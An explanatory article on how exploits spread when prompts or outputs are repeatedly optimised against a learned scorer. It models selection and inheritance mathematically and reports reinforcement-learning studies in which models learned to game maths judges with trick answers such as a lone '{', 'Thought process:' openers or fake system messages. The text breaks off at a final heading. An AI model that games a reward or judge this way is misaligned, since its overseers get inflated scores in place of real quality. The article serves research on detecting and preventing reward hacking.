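# Artifact takeover when prompts or outputs are repeatedly optimised against a learned scorer

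## What does artifact takeover mean?

Artifact takeover is a failure of automated search. A program generates many prompts or answers, a trained model rates them, and the program builds the next batch from those with the highest ratings. If the model overrates candidates with a certain feature, any candidate that happens to have it is more likely to be used for the next batch, and the new candidates can inherit the feature. After enough batches, most candidates can have it even though it hasn't improved their quality.

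People cannot read thousands of answers per batch, so a trained model rates them instead. This works only to the extent that the ratings remain reliable when prompts or outputs are repeatedly optimised to score well. "Artifact takeover" is a descriptive name for one way the ratings become unreliable, not an established term. Most of the relevant research uses the term "reward hacking".

### The loop, round by round

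The loop is easiest to follow when the candidates are outputs. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a version that writes computer programs. The loop picks a parent program from a stored pool, favouring high scores, and puts its code into a prompt with a description of the problem and a request for improvement. A language model returns an edited program, an evaluator runs and scores it, and the loop adds the program and its score to the pool. The cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times.

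Their test problem was to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii, and hand-written code scored the results. They warn that a single program with an inflated score can become the parent of most new programs, which spreads its trick through the pool. The warning also applies to trained scorers.

When the candidates are prompts, the loop must first generate answers to score. Each candidate is an instruction, such as "Answer questions about small-business tax and show your working." The loop runs a model under that instruction on a batch of sample questions, the scorer rates the answers, and their average rating becomes the instruction's score. A language model then rewrites the few best instructions into a new set, which the loop scores the same way. Because the scorer reads only the answers, a phrase in an instruction can raise the score through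 the scorer's mistakes only if it affects the answers. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a misleading explanation in one refined answer may affect that answer alone, while a misleading line in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers.

In either version, a candidate is one prompt or output being optimised, the population is the current set of candidates, and a round is one pass through proposing, scoring and selecting. Selection pressure is how strongly a round favours high scores, so keeping the best of 50 candidates applies more pressure than keeping the better of two. Some of the most useful evidence comes from reinforcement learning, a related procedure in which the scores are used to adjust the weights of the model that writes the answers. Reinforcement learning keeps no list of candidates from round to round, so the population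 is instead the model's distribution of outputs.

### Why a learned scorer errs

A learned scorer is a trained model whose ratings decide which candidates are kept. It may be a reward model fitted to human choices between pairs of answers, a classifier, or a general language model that judges against a rubric. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to compression. People value truthfulness, tone, safety and much else in an answer, but the scorer returns one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same rating. Uneven training data makes this worse. The data cover some kinds of answer densely and others hardly at all, and strong optimisation pushes the search toward the thinly covered ones, where the score depends mostly on superficial features that often accompany quality, such as length, an authoritative tone and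 tidy formatting. When an AI judge replaces the human raters, the reward also reflects its blind spots.

High accuracy on ordinary answers does little to protect a scorer from artifact takeover. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested judges that compare an answer to a maths problem with a reference answer. One of them, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, had an accuracy of 0.979 but accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63% of 471 problems and the bare words "Thought process:" on 61%. These percentages are false-positive rates, which measure how often the scorer accepts a pattern that it should reject. Accuracy can be high despite these rates because ordinary answers rarely look like that. Of 174,760 responses from the small model that Lyu and colleagues later trained, only 19 fell into any of the 14 families of trick answers under study. Such answers become common only through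 a search, so a validation set drawn from normal use would contain almost none of them.

### Telling a takeover from an improvement

The target is the quality that the scorer should measure, such as the correctness of a tax answer. An independent check is a measure of the target that the loop does not optimise, such as human review or separately written tests. An artifact is a feature of candidates that spreads through the loop without improving the target. (Wahi uses the word more broadly, for any text that a system stores.) An exploit is an artifact that spreads because the scorer overrates it. A carrier is a candidate that has the artifact. Rewriting can remove the artifact, so the inheritance rate is the share of a carrier's rewritten descendants that still have it. Takeover occurs when an artifact goes from being rare to being present in a stated majority of the population.

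When measuring takeover, three conditions should hold together: more than half of the population carries the feature, this remains true for at least three rounds in a row, and the independent check shows no matching gain from the feature itself. The numbers are conventions, but there are reasons for them. When more than half of the population carries the feature, a parent picked at random is more likely than not to be a carrier. Requiring several rounds guards against chance results in small populations. If a loop produces carriers 40% of the time, a population of 20 will contain 11 or more of them in about one round in eight.

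Studies of reinforcement learning use different thresholds, often lower ones, because their purpose is to identify when the problem begins. Lyu and colleagues record an event when the share of outputs that show a pattern, are wrong and pass the judge has risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses a threshold of a 25% hacking rate, also at two evaluations in a row. The nearest precedent for a majority rule is *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), which counts a model as hacking once exploiting responses outnumber correct ones. This can happen when exploiting responses make up well under half of the total, if many of the others are simply wrong.

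An invented example shows why the carrier count is not enough. Twenty prompts tell a model how to answer tax questions. A judge scores the answers from 0 to 100. Accountants record the percentage that are correct, but their verdicts are not used in the optimisation. An ordinary prompt gets 60 from the judge and 60% from the accountants. A prompt that makes the model ask for the tax year first gets 75 from the judge and 75% from the accountants. A prompt that makes the model claim to have checked its answer against the tax code, and changes nothing else, gets 85 from the judge and 60% from the accountants. In each row below, a phrase spreads from one prompt to all twenty, and the figures are for a typical prompt before and after the spread.

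| What spreads | Judge's score | Correct answers | After deleting the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polite greeting, in the prompt that also asks for the tax year | 60 → 75 | 60% → 75% | 75 and 75% |
| The claim to have checked, among ordinary prompts | 60 → 85 | 60% → 60% | 60 and 60% |
| The claim to have checked, in an ordinary prompt among prompts that ask for the tax year | 75 → 85 | 75% → 60% | 60 and 60% |

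The greeting is a harmless marker that took over because it appeared alongside something useful. Anyone who watched only the trend would credit it with the improvement, but deleting it and measuring again shows that it contributed nothing. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, describe the same accident in evolutionary search, where features of small value become fixed through early association with valuable ones or through bad luck. The claim to have checked is an exploit. It wastes effort among ordinary prompts without changing their quality. Among good prompts it does damage by displacing the instruction to ask for the tax year, and deleting the claim afterwards does not restore that instruction.

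Real runs can fall between these rows. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known flaws in a reward by adding a bonus for a chosen feature to a language-model judge's score. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, their starting model scored 42.8, and training without a planted flaw raised this to 47.4. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the score to 36.1. Training with a bonus for certain words raised it to 44.4, a smaller gain than without a planted flaw. The criterion refers to a *matching* gain because a rise in the check score does not by itself rule out takeover by a feature that has spread.

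The independent evaluation can also be wrong. Wahi calls the true reward an idealisation and asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures. Lyu and colleagues' rule-based answer checker agreed with a blind hand audit on 195 of 200 responses, and the five disagreements were all correct answers outside the expected box. Wang and colleagues used a weaker reference during training, the judge's score without the bonus. Exploiting a flaw the judge already had would raise both the reward and the reference.

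### Three processes, and what persists in each

How an artifact reaches a majority depends on what the system carries over from one round to the next. Wahi distinguishes three processes on this basis.

In concentration by selection, a selection rule favours a generator's highest-scoring outputs. The generator, scorer and rule stay the same between calls, and no call uses earlier answers. The standard case is best-of-n, which draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. In a worked example with five possible outputs, Wahi gives the top score to an output that the generator produces 0.5% of the time and that is worth 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Best-of-n returns this output if it appears at least once in the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.995ⁿ. That is about 5% for n = 10 and more than half from n = 139, so users then see the bad output most of the time.

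In adaptation to a fixed scorer, an optimiser repeatedly revises weights or prompts while the scorer stays the same. Changes accumulate in the model's weights during training and in the text of the prompt during prompt search. A loop that stores outputs and rewrites them arguably belongs here too, because each stored output goes into a later request for improvement, even though the model doing the rewriting never changes. Once later rounds can inherit an exploit, it no longer matters much how rarely the original generator would have produced it. Prompts have the advantage that people can read them, compare versions and roll them back. But Wahi cautions that a one-line instruction can change behaviour substantially, so reading a prompt does not replace testing it.

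Mutual adaptation begins when developers also revise the scorer in response to what the search has found, for example by retraining the reward model or rewriting the judge's rubric. The next round then uses the revised scorer but starts from candidates shaped by the old one. Repeated revision does not necessarily produce a sound scorer. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that the search and the scorer often settle on shared blind spots.

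Practical systems combine these processes. A prompt can make an exploit more common, best-of-n then selects it, and training on the selected answers encodes it in the weights. Wahi concludes that a defence at the last step alone may miss how the earlier steps changed the supply of candidates, and recommends testing the combined system even if each part has already been tested.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

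The idea of an exploit comes from the literature on reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early source for the term, includes an example from evolutionary search in which a genetic algorithm had to produce a circuit that keeps time but instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes gaming a reward, where the reward function wrongly gives high marks to undesired behaviour, from tampering with the process that computes it. Artifact takeover is a kind of gaming. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. An exploit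 that leaves quality unchanged doesn't fit that definition well. It does fit the wider definition in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which requires only that the measured objective improve through omissions or artifacts instead of through a better outcome. "Artifacts" in that definition are defects of the measurement, whereas here the word means features of the candidates.

The term "takeover" comes from evolutionary computation. Rudolph, in *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules*, credits Goldberg and Deb with the idea of takeover time, which is the number of rounds it takes for copies of the best individual to fill the population, starting from a single copy and applying only selection. (Goldberg and Deb stop counting when all but one are copies.) With artifacts, a feature spreads rather than a whole candidate, and an exploit ranks best only because the scorer overrates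 it. Lyu and colleagues use "takeover" in much this sense when they note that one trick answer crowds out the others within a run. Rudolph adds that takeover time means little if every copy of the best individual can die out. This matters for rare artifacts, because a feature that starts in one candidate may be lost in a rewrite before selection has had time to favour it.

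## How does repeated selection spread a rare artifact?

A rare artifact spreads if each prompt or output that contains it (a carrier) leaves, on average, more than one carrier in the next round. That depends on how often carriers win the comparisons used to choose parents and how often rewriting preserves the artifact.

### Selection with perfect copying

Suppose a loop fills each place in the next round by holding a tournament, in which it draws k candidates at random and copies the highest scorer. Suppose also that every carrier of the artifact outscores every non-carrier, copying is exact, and the population is so large that chance has no effect. Carriers start as a share p of the population.

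A candidate without the artifact can win only if all k entrants lack it, which has probability (1 − p)^k. This is therefore the share of candidates without the artifact after one round. Each further round raises that share to the power k again, so after T rounds the carriers' share is

1 − (1 − p)^(k^T).

With p = 1% and k = 4, the carriers' share rises to 3.9% after one round, then to 14.9%, 47.4% and 92.4% over the next three. The share almost quadruples at first because a rare carrier is nearly always drawn against opponents without the artifact. The growth rate falls as more tournaments include more than one carrier, since each tournament has only one winner.

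Goldberg and Deb derived this formula for genetic algorithms, which evolve strings of symbols through selection and random change. In their version, the growing class consists of the best candidates. The same formula applies to candidates that carry an artifact because it depends only on which candidates win, so a carrier that ranks first through the scorer's mistake multiplies as fast as a candidate that ranks first on merit.

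The prompt search described earlier follows a slightly different rule, keeping the few best candidates and rewriting only those. If it keeps the best quarter, the share of candidates with the artifact quadruples each round until every kept candidate has it, going from 4% to 16%, 64% and then 100%.

The exponent is k^T because T rounds with tournaments of size k have the same effect as a single best-of-n selection with n = k^T. For example, the winner of a tournament among four candidates, each of which has already won a tournament of four, is the best of 16 original draws. *BOND* (2024), which presents a method for training a language model to imitate its own best-of-n answers, states this equivalence for language models. In Wahi's example, four rounds with k = 4, equivalent to best-of-256, would raise the bad output's share of the answers from 0.5% to 72%.

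Modest settings in each round can thus add up to strong selection pressure. *BOND* uses this effect deliberately. In a summarisation experiment, its method trained a model to imitate the best of two or four answers, then repeated the process from the improved model. The reward kept rising after single-stage versions, which imitated the best of n = 4, 8 or 16 answers, had levelled off. The curves plot the reward model's score, so they are evidence that selection pressure accumulated, not that the summaries improved. The paper also warns that too large an n eventually causes overoptimisation.

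The equivalence holds only if there are enough distinct candidates. A loop that only copies from a stored population of 100 never has more than 100 distinct candidates, so no number of rounds can make it equivalent to 256 fresh draws. A model that generates new outputs in every round doesn't have this limit.

### Takeover time

How long does one carrier need to fill a population of N? At Goldberg and Deb's stopping point, one candidate short of the whole population, (1 − 1/N)^(k^T) equals 1/N. This gives k^T ≈ N ln N, and hence a takeover time of about

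(ln N + ln ln N) / ln k.

For N = 100, the numerator is 6.13, so takeover takes about 4.4 rounds with k = 4 or 8.8 rounds with k = 2. With k = 4, the artifact reaches a bare majority after about three rounds. Increasing the population a hundredfold, to 10,000 candidates, raises the takeover time with k = 4 only to 8.2 rounds.

Takeover is much slower if a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. Goldberg and Deb find that the best candidate then needs about (N ln N)/c rounds to take over, where c measures how steeply scores rise from the worst candidate to the best. With N = 100 and c = 1, that is about 460 rounds. Takeover is slow mainly because the runners-up score almost as highly as the best candidate and multiply almost as fast.

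An exploit may have a larger score advantage than that. With two classes of candidate, Goldberg and Deb's solution implies that each round multiplies the ratio of carriers to others by the ratio of their scores. In the earlier tax example, the claim to have checked the answer raised a prompt's score from 60 to 85. Under proportional selection, one such prompt among 100 would need about 13 rounds to reach a majority. If the claim raised the score only from 60 to 63, it would need about 94. Tournaments would take about three rounds in both cases, as long as carriers always outscored the others. Selection by rank therefore spreads an artifact as fast when the scorer's error is small but consistent as when it is large.

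Some loops add one candidate at a time and delete the worst, instead of replacing the whole population at once. Goldberg and Deb analysed Genitor, a program of this kind. Even if it chose parents without regard to score, the deletions alone would multiply a rare top-scoring class by about 2.7 for every N additions. With the strongest preference for high-ranking parents that they considered, the factor was about 7.4. Estimating selection pressure from the choice of parents alone therefore misses much of it in such a loop.

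### When rewriting loses the artifact

Prompt and output searches rewrite their parents, so the inheritance rate, h, now matters. The following is a simple illustrative model that adds h to Goldberg and Deb's formula, not a published result about language models. In each round the carriers' share changes from p to

h × [1 − (1 − p)^k].

While p is small, the bracket is close to kp, so each round multiplies the share by about hk. A rare artifact spreads only if hk is greater than 1.

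With k = 4 and h = 0.9, the factor is 3.6. An artifact that starts at 1% reaches 3.5%, 12.1%, 36.3% and 75.2% over four rounds, then settles at 90%. With h = 0.2, the factor is 0.8, and the share falls from 1% to 0.8%, 0.6%, 0.5% and 0.4%. After ten rounds it is about 0.1%. The artifact declines even though carriers still beat every other candidate, because rewriting destroys it faster than selection multiplies it.

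| Inheritance rate h | Growth factor while rare (k = 4) | Share after four rounds, from 1% | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 92.4% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 75.2% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 24.2% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.9% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4% | 0% |

An artifact can spread without taking over, as the row for h = 0.3 shows. That artifact passes the test hk > 1, but rewriting removes it so often that its share never exceeds 12%. In this model, a lasting majority requires h to exceed 0.5 / (1 − 0.5^k), which is 0.53 for k = 4 and 0.67 for k = 2. If fewer than half of rewrites preserve an artifact, it cannot hold a majority however strong the selection is, unless rewriting also creates it.

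Research on genetic algorithms uses the same condition in different notation. Goldberg and Deb multiply a pattern's growth from selection by the chance that it survives the algorithm's random changes. They calculate that with Genitor's growth factor of 7.4, a pattern could still become more common if those changes destroyed it up to 86% of the time.

Cerf (2014), in *The quasispecies regime for the simple genetic algorithm with ranking selection*, proves a stronger result for strings of zeros and ones. The result depends on the tournament size multiplied by the probability that a string escapes both crossover (the exchange of segments between two parents) and mutation (the random change of single digits). This product is roughly the expected number of intact offspring of the best string. If it is below 1, in the case he analyses, a single best string among inferior ones very probably disappears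 within a number of generations proportional to the logarithm of the population size. If it is above 1, an advantageous new string spreads to a substantial fraction of the population with a probability that does not shrink as the population grows. Cerf cautions that these results are for very large populations and that their relevance to practical problems is hard to establish.

His practical advice is to set the quantity slightly above 1. Below that level the algorithm cannot retain its discoveries, while far above it the population converges too early on the current best. In a loop with a learned scorer, however, the condition that lets a real improvement spread also lets an exploit spread if the two have the same inheritance rate and score advantage. Weakening selection until no exploit can spread would stop those improvements as well. Barring flagged candidates from becoming parents avoids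 this to the extent that exploits are flagged and improvements are not.

### The error threshold

Cerf derived his results using an earlier theory about self-copying molecules. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen modelled molecules that copy themselves with occasional errors. As Musso and Feverati (2011) explain in *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines*, he found that if the error rate is low enough, the population forms a cloud of variants around the fastest-copying sequence. Beyond a critical rate, called the error threshold, selection can no longer preserve that sequence and its information is lost. The corresponding threshold for a rare artifact is hk = 1.

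Musso and Feverati derived the threshold for tournaments of two and compared it with simulations. They evolved populations of 300 Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers, for 50,000 generations. A machine scored points for writing ones where a target pattern had them and lost points for writing them elsewhere. In large populations, the best class could survive only if a machine's copies kept its performance more than half the time (hk > 1 with k = 2). Each additional instruction in use was another place where a mutation could do damage, so the threshold limited the amount of working code. In 3,740 runs, the best machines seldom exceeded this limit.

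Length matters because an artifact may be much shorter than the prompt that carries it. Suppose rewriting changes each word independently with a probability of 1%. A three-word phrase survives intact 97% of the time, but a 200-word prompt only 13%. With k = 4, the phrase has a growth factor of 3.9 and the complete prompt has one of 0.5. The phrase can therefore take over a population in which hardly any two prompts are identical, and a search for duplicate prompts would miss it.

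John Holland's schema theorem is a formal version of this argument for genetic algorithms. Abel and Rizos (2014) state it clearly in *Genetic Algorithms and the Search for Viable String Vacua*. A pattern's expected growth is the average score of its carriers, divided by the population's average score and multiplied by the pattern's chance of survival. That chance falls with the number of symbols in the pattern and, under crossover, with the distance between its first and last symbols, so short, compact patterns spread best. Abel and Rizos also show that mutation keeps even a favoured pattern slightly short of the whole population. They warn that exponential growth is at best a short phase in populations of the usual 50 to 100 candidates.

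The inheritance rate of an artifact has to be measured, because language models do not change words independently. They may preserve a whole sentence because it looks like an instruction, or drop a phrase because it looks redundant. The rate can be measured by running the loop's usual rewriting request on a set of carriers and counting how many of the results still have the artifact. A rate measured on one rewriting model, or with one request, may not hold for another.

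### Overlapping scores and small populations

So far we have assumed that every carrier outscores every non-carrier. In practice, a poor answer with an exploit may score below a good answer without one, and the scorer may give the same answer different scores. Let w be the probability that a lone carrier wins a tournament it enters. It enters about k tournaments per round on average, so it leaves an expected hkw surviving carriers, and the condition for spreading becomes hkw > 1.

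If an artifact doesn't affect the score, a lone carrier wins one tournament in k, so kw = 1 and selection neither helps nor hurts it. If scores follow a bell curve and the artifact raises them by one standard deviation, a lone carrier wins about 55% of tournaments of four. The growth factor before rewriting is then 2.2, compared with 4 if the carrier always won. A gain of half a standard deviation gives a factor of about 1.6. These figures are calculated from the simple model. Goldberg and Deb's published result for tournaments of two is that if the better candidate wins with probability 0.75, its class at first grows by a factor of 1.5. An artifact with that advantage can spread only if h exceeds two thirds.

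Errors in the comparison usually slow a takeover without preventing it. Simoncini, Collard and colleagues placed one superior candidate among 400 on a grid where candidates competed only with their neighbours (*On the influence of selection operators on performances in cellular Genetic Algorithms*, 2008). Across 1,000 simulations per setting, takeover took steadily longer as the worse of two candidates became more likely to win. When the worse one won 80% to 85% of the time, the superior candidate still filled the grid, after about 70 to 80 rounds.

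In a small population, a new exploit may vanish by chance, because no tournament draws its only carrier or because every rewrite drops it. If the number of surviving carriers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for rare events, a lone carrier's line dies out about 3% of the time with a growth factor of 3.6, 16% with a factor of 2.2, and 69% with a factor of 1.2. This calculation treats carriers' descendants as independent, which is reasonable while carriers are few. Cerf's proofs use the same kind of branching process, and Rudolph calculates takeover probabilities as well as takeover times.

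Identical runs can therefore end differently: an exploit may dominate one and never appear in the next. A clean run shows only that the exploit failed to establish itself that time. Established artifacts are much harder to lose by chance. Musso and Feverati note that the expected time to extinction grows by several orders of magnitude once the error rate drops below the threshold, and Cerf finds that it grows exponentially with population size.

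Many evolutionary algorithms also use elitism, which means copying the best candidate unchanged into the next round. This prevents good discoveries from being lost in rewriting, but it also protects a carrier of the artifact when that carrier has the top score. In the simple model with 100 candidates, k = 4 and h = 0.2, the artifact disappears without elitism but stays in about four candidates indefinitely if one carrier is protected. That is far from a takeover, but the artifact is still present if a later change to the rewriting request raises h.

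### When rewriting keeps inventing the artifact

A language model may also add the artifact to descendants of candidates that lacked it. Let u be the probability that it does so in one rewrite. Each round then changes the carriers' share from p to

h × [1 − (1 − p)^k] + u × (1 − p)^k.

Eremeev (2018) derives a general result in *On Proportions of Fit Individuals in Population of Mutation-Based Evolutionary Algorithm*, and this is its simplest case, with only two score levels. Carriers form the upper level, h is the probability of staying there after mutation, and u is the probability of reaching it from below.

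Reinvention has its greatest effect near the threshold and in small populations. With k = 4, h = 0.9 and u = 1%, a large population that starts with no carriers has 82% carriers after five rounds. A population of 20 produces a new carrier in about 18% of rounds, so an exploit lost by chance soon reappears. When hk is below 1, reinvention at this rate cannot start a takeover, but it keeps the artifact in circulation. With h = 0.2, the share of carriers settles at about 3.6%, more than three times the rate of invention.

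The starting share p and the invention rate u are properties of the models that write the candidates, not of the scorer. An exploit's exposure depends on both p and u, and on how often the scorer wrongly accepts the exploit.

### Spread without reward

Rewriting alone can make a feature common in a population, even if the scorer gives it no credit. Suppose a rewriting model keeps a stock phrase with probability h and adds it to a prompt that lacks it with probability u. Without selection, the share of prompts containing the phrase settles at u / (1 − h + u). If the model keeps the phrase 90% of the time and adds it to 30% of the prompts that lack it, the phrase ends up in 75% of the population. A rising count alone therefore doesn't show that the scorer rewards the phrase, because the rewriting model can cause the same rise.

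Hitchhiking is the spread of a feature through its association with a valuable one. The polite greeting in the earlier tax example spread this way, because it shared a prompt with the useful instruction to ask for the tax year. Imperfect inheritance limits hitchhiking. Suppose that k = 4, that 1% of prompts contain both features and the rest contain neither, and that rewriting always keeps the useful instruction but keeps the greeting only 90% of the time. The greeting is then in 61%, 59% and 53% of prompts after rounds four, five and six, which is just long enough to count as a takeover. It falls to 48% after round seven and keeps falling. An exploit with the same inheritance rate would stay at 90%, because selection would keep replacing the copies that rewriting removed.

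A long list of descendants does not show that a candidate's own features were worth anything. Whitacre (2007), in *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms*, measured a candidate's influence by the largest number of descendants it had in any later generation. Some candidates scored highly only because one important descendant appeared further down the line.

Drift is spread by pure chance. Random draws give some candidates several copies and others none, so variety disappears even if all scores are equal. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) measured how long this takes, using strings of 100 binary digits with equal scores and no mutation or crossover. With ordinary random draws, all strings became identical after an average of 205 rounds in populations of 100, 394 in populations of 200 and 818 in populations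 of 400, so the time was roughly proportional to population size.

Drift is therefore unlikely to explain an artifact that goes from one candidate in 100 to a majority in five rounds. Under exact copying, a neutral feature that starts in one candidate out of 100 also has only a 1% chance of ever spreading to the whole population. Drift matters more in small populations. If the same proportionality held for 20 candidates, uniformity would take around 40 rounds, and a long prompt search could run for that many.

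Replacing independent random draws with evenly spaced ones removes the drift that random draws cause, because each of several equally scored candidates then receives exactly one copy. When Gulayeva and colleagues tested evenly spaced draws, the populations had still not become uniform after 100,000 rounds. This method does not stop an exploit with a higher score from spreading.

### Bloat

Genetic programming evolves computer programs, which are known to accumulate code that contributes nothing to their output. This spread without reward is called bloat. It can be measured in Musso and Feverati's Turing machines, which gained new states at a fixed rate. The new states were inactive at first, so they could not change the score. At the highest rate of addition, a machine would have had about 57,000 states by the end, each with two instructions. At the mutation rate that gave the best results,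 the best machines had only about 334 active instructions on average, or roughly 0.3%.

In this experiment the loop itself supplied the extra code, and there was no selection against it. Useless code can also gain an indirect advantage when each rewrite alters a fixed number of places. If a program consists of ten working lines and each rewrite damages one line at random, every rewrite damages a working line. With 90 useless lines added, only 10% do. The longer program scores no better, but its descendants keep its score more often. This explanation does not fit Musso and Feverati's machines, where each instruction had the same chance of mutating however many others there were.

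The inactive code also had some value. The machines performed best at the highest rate of added states, and Musso and Feverati suggest that inactive code made later improvements easier to find because it could mutate without harm. A feature may therefore have helped the search reach its present state even if deleting it now has no effect.

In prompt search, the nearest equivalent of bloat would be a growing number of instructions that make no difference to the answers. A longer prompt isn't necessarily bloated, since it may contain more useful guidance. Measuring bloat requires removing instructions one at a time and in groups, rerunning the prompt on fresh questions, and comparing both the judge's score and the independent check. Group removal is needed because two instructions that repeat each other will each look useless when deleted alone. The rates in genetic algorithms and Turing machines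 can't be used to estimate the result, because programmers set the rates of change directly in those systems, and a language model's rewriting has no such setting.

### Separating selection from rewriting

A rising carrier count can thus come from the choice of parents, from what happens during rewriting, or from both. The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, divides the change exactly. Let z be 1 for a carrier and 0 for any other candidate, let d be a candidate's number of descendants in the next round, and let Δz be the average difference between its descendants' z and its own. With d̄ as the average number of descendants, the change in the carriers' share is

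Δp = Cov(d, z) / d̄ + E(d × Δz) / d̄.

The covariance in the first term is positive when carriers have more descendants than other candidates. It measures selection, including luck in the draws. The second term averages over all parents, weighting each by its number of descendants. It measures what rewriting added and removed.

In a hypothetical pool of 20 prompts, four contain a phrase. Ten of the 20 prompts in the next round descend from those four, and eight of the ten keep the phrase. The other ten descend from prompts without the phrase, but one gains it in rewriting. The share of prompts with the phrase rises from 20% to 45%. Selection adds 30 percentage points, because prompts with the phrase produce half of the next round instead of a fifth. Rewriting subtracts 5 points, because it removes the phrase twice and adds it once.

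The division is most useful when the carriers' share hardly changes. In the model with k = 4 and h = 0.9, the share levels off at 90%, where selection adds 10 points each round and rewriting removes 10. When the rewriting model inserts a stock phrase by default, the selection term is close to zero and the growth comes from the rewriting term. The first case calls for a repair to the scoring or selection, and the second for a repair to the rewriting request.

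*Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (Bashir, 2011) uses an extended version of the equation to measure how much each operation in a genetic algorithm contributes to progress, and uses the result to judge when the search has converged. A prompt loop can do something similar if it records every candidate's parents, and it can assign half of a merged candidate to each of its two parents.

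A real improvement, an exploit and a hitchhiker can all give the equation the same positive first term, and so can luck in a small population. The equation therefore does not show why carriers had more descendants. Telling these causes apart still requires deleting the feature and consulting the independent check.

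## Which flaw in the scorer is exploited first?

A list of the trick answers that a scorer accepts does not show which one a search will exploit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared two judges of maths answers, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the same model after further training as a judge. Both accepted prepared trick answers at high rates. But when each judge supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, the model in training exploited only R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B.

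Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that a judge can reward a trick answer only if the model in training produces it, so a flaw has no effect while answers that exploit it are rare enough. Predicting which flaw will be exploited first therefore requires measuring both the judge and the model in training.

### Exposure

Exposure is the expected number of rewards that a pattern earns per training step at the start of training:

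exposure = N × p × FPR.

Here N is the number of answers per step, p (the propensity) is the share of the starting model's answers that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on that pattern.

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that the model produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time receives about 6.1 rewards per step (256 × 0.04 × 0.60). A pattern that the model produces 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time receives about 0.7. The more common pattern is rewarded almost nine times as often, despite its lower acceptance rate.

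To test whether exposure predicts exploitation, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on maths problems with integer answers. In each step of the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems. The judge accepted or rejected each answer, and its verdict was the only reward. GRPO then compared the eight answers to each problem and adjusted the model's weights to make the better-rewarded answers more likely and the rest less likely.

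The trick answers came from 14 families, including lone punctuation marks, openers such as "Thought process:", bare claims of correctness and fake system messages. Even with a judge that accepted them all, their combined exposure in the original model would have been below 0.03, so the researchers made the model produce them more often. They briefly fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with trick answers. They made three starting models this way. Each family made up 0.3% of the examples for one model, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third, and the order varied between families so that how often a model produced a family was unrelated to how readily a judge accepted it. The researchers then sampled from the models to measure how often each family appeared, and recorded every exposure before training began.

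### What the main runs found

The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Twenty-four of them used four judges, three starting models and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. Nine more used three other judges on the hard problems, and the last three were controls without seeded trick answers. By the five-point rule described earlier, exploitation occurred in 12 runs, all with seeded trick answers and hard problems.

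In all 12 runs, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. The false-positive rate alone identified the right pattern in 6 runs, and propensity alone in 2. In 5 runs, the exploited pattern ranked first on neither factor.

The false-positive rate did much better at separating the patterns a model exploited from those it did not. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, exploited patterns had higher exposure in about 97% of comparisons with unexploited ones, and a higher false-positive rate in about 94%. Testing the judge alone is therefore a reasonable way to list dangerous flaws, but it poorly predicts which one a model will exploit first.

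The 12 runs started from only three models, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent runs would be. They also do not establish that equal weights are exactly right when multiplying the two factors. On a logarithmic scale, the weight on propensity could be anywhere from about half to 1.7 times the weight on the false-positive rate, and the score would still rank every winner first.

Exposure also explains why R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B was exploited more often than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, even though it judged ordinary answers more accurately. The DeepSeek judge accepted "{" on only 13% of problems and "Thought process:" on 37%, compared with the rates above 60% given earlier for R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. On the hard problems, training against R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B led to exploitation from all three starting models. Training against the DeepSeek judge led to exploitation only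 from the one starting model whose highest exposure reached 1.92. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in any main run. For the three additional judges, this threshold correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs.

Patterns with higher exposure were also exploited sooner. The first step at which exploitation was detectable was roughly 280 divided by the exposure, as one would expect if exploitation begins after a fairly constant number of rewards. By this rule, exploitation would be detectable around step 45 for the pattern with an exposure of 6.1, and after about 400 steps for the one with 0.7, which is longer than these runs lasted. The exploited patterns had actually collected between 234 and 804 rewards by the time exploitation was detectable. They collected them faster than their exposure implied because training was already making the patterns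 more common.

### Predictions recorded in advance

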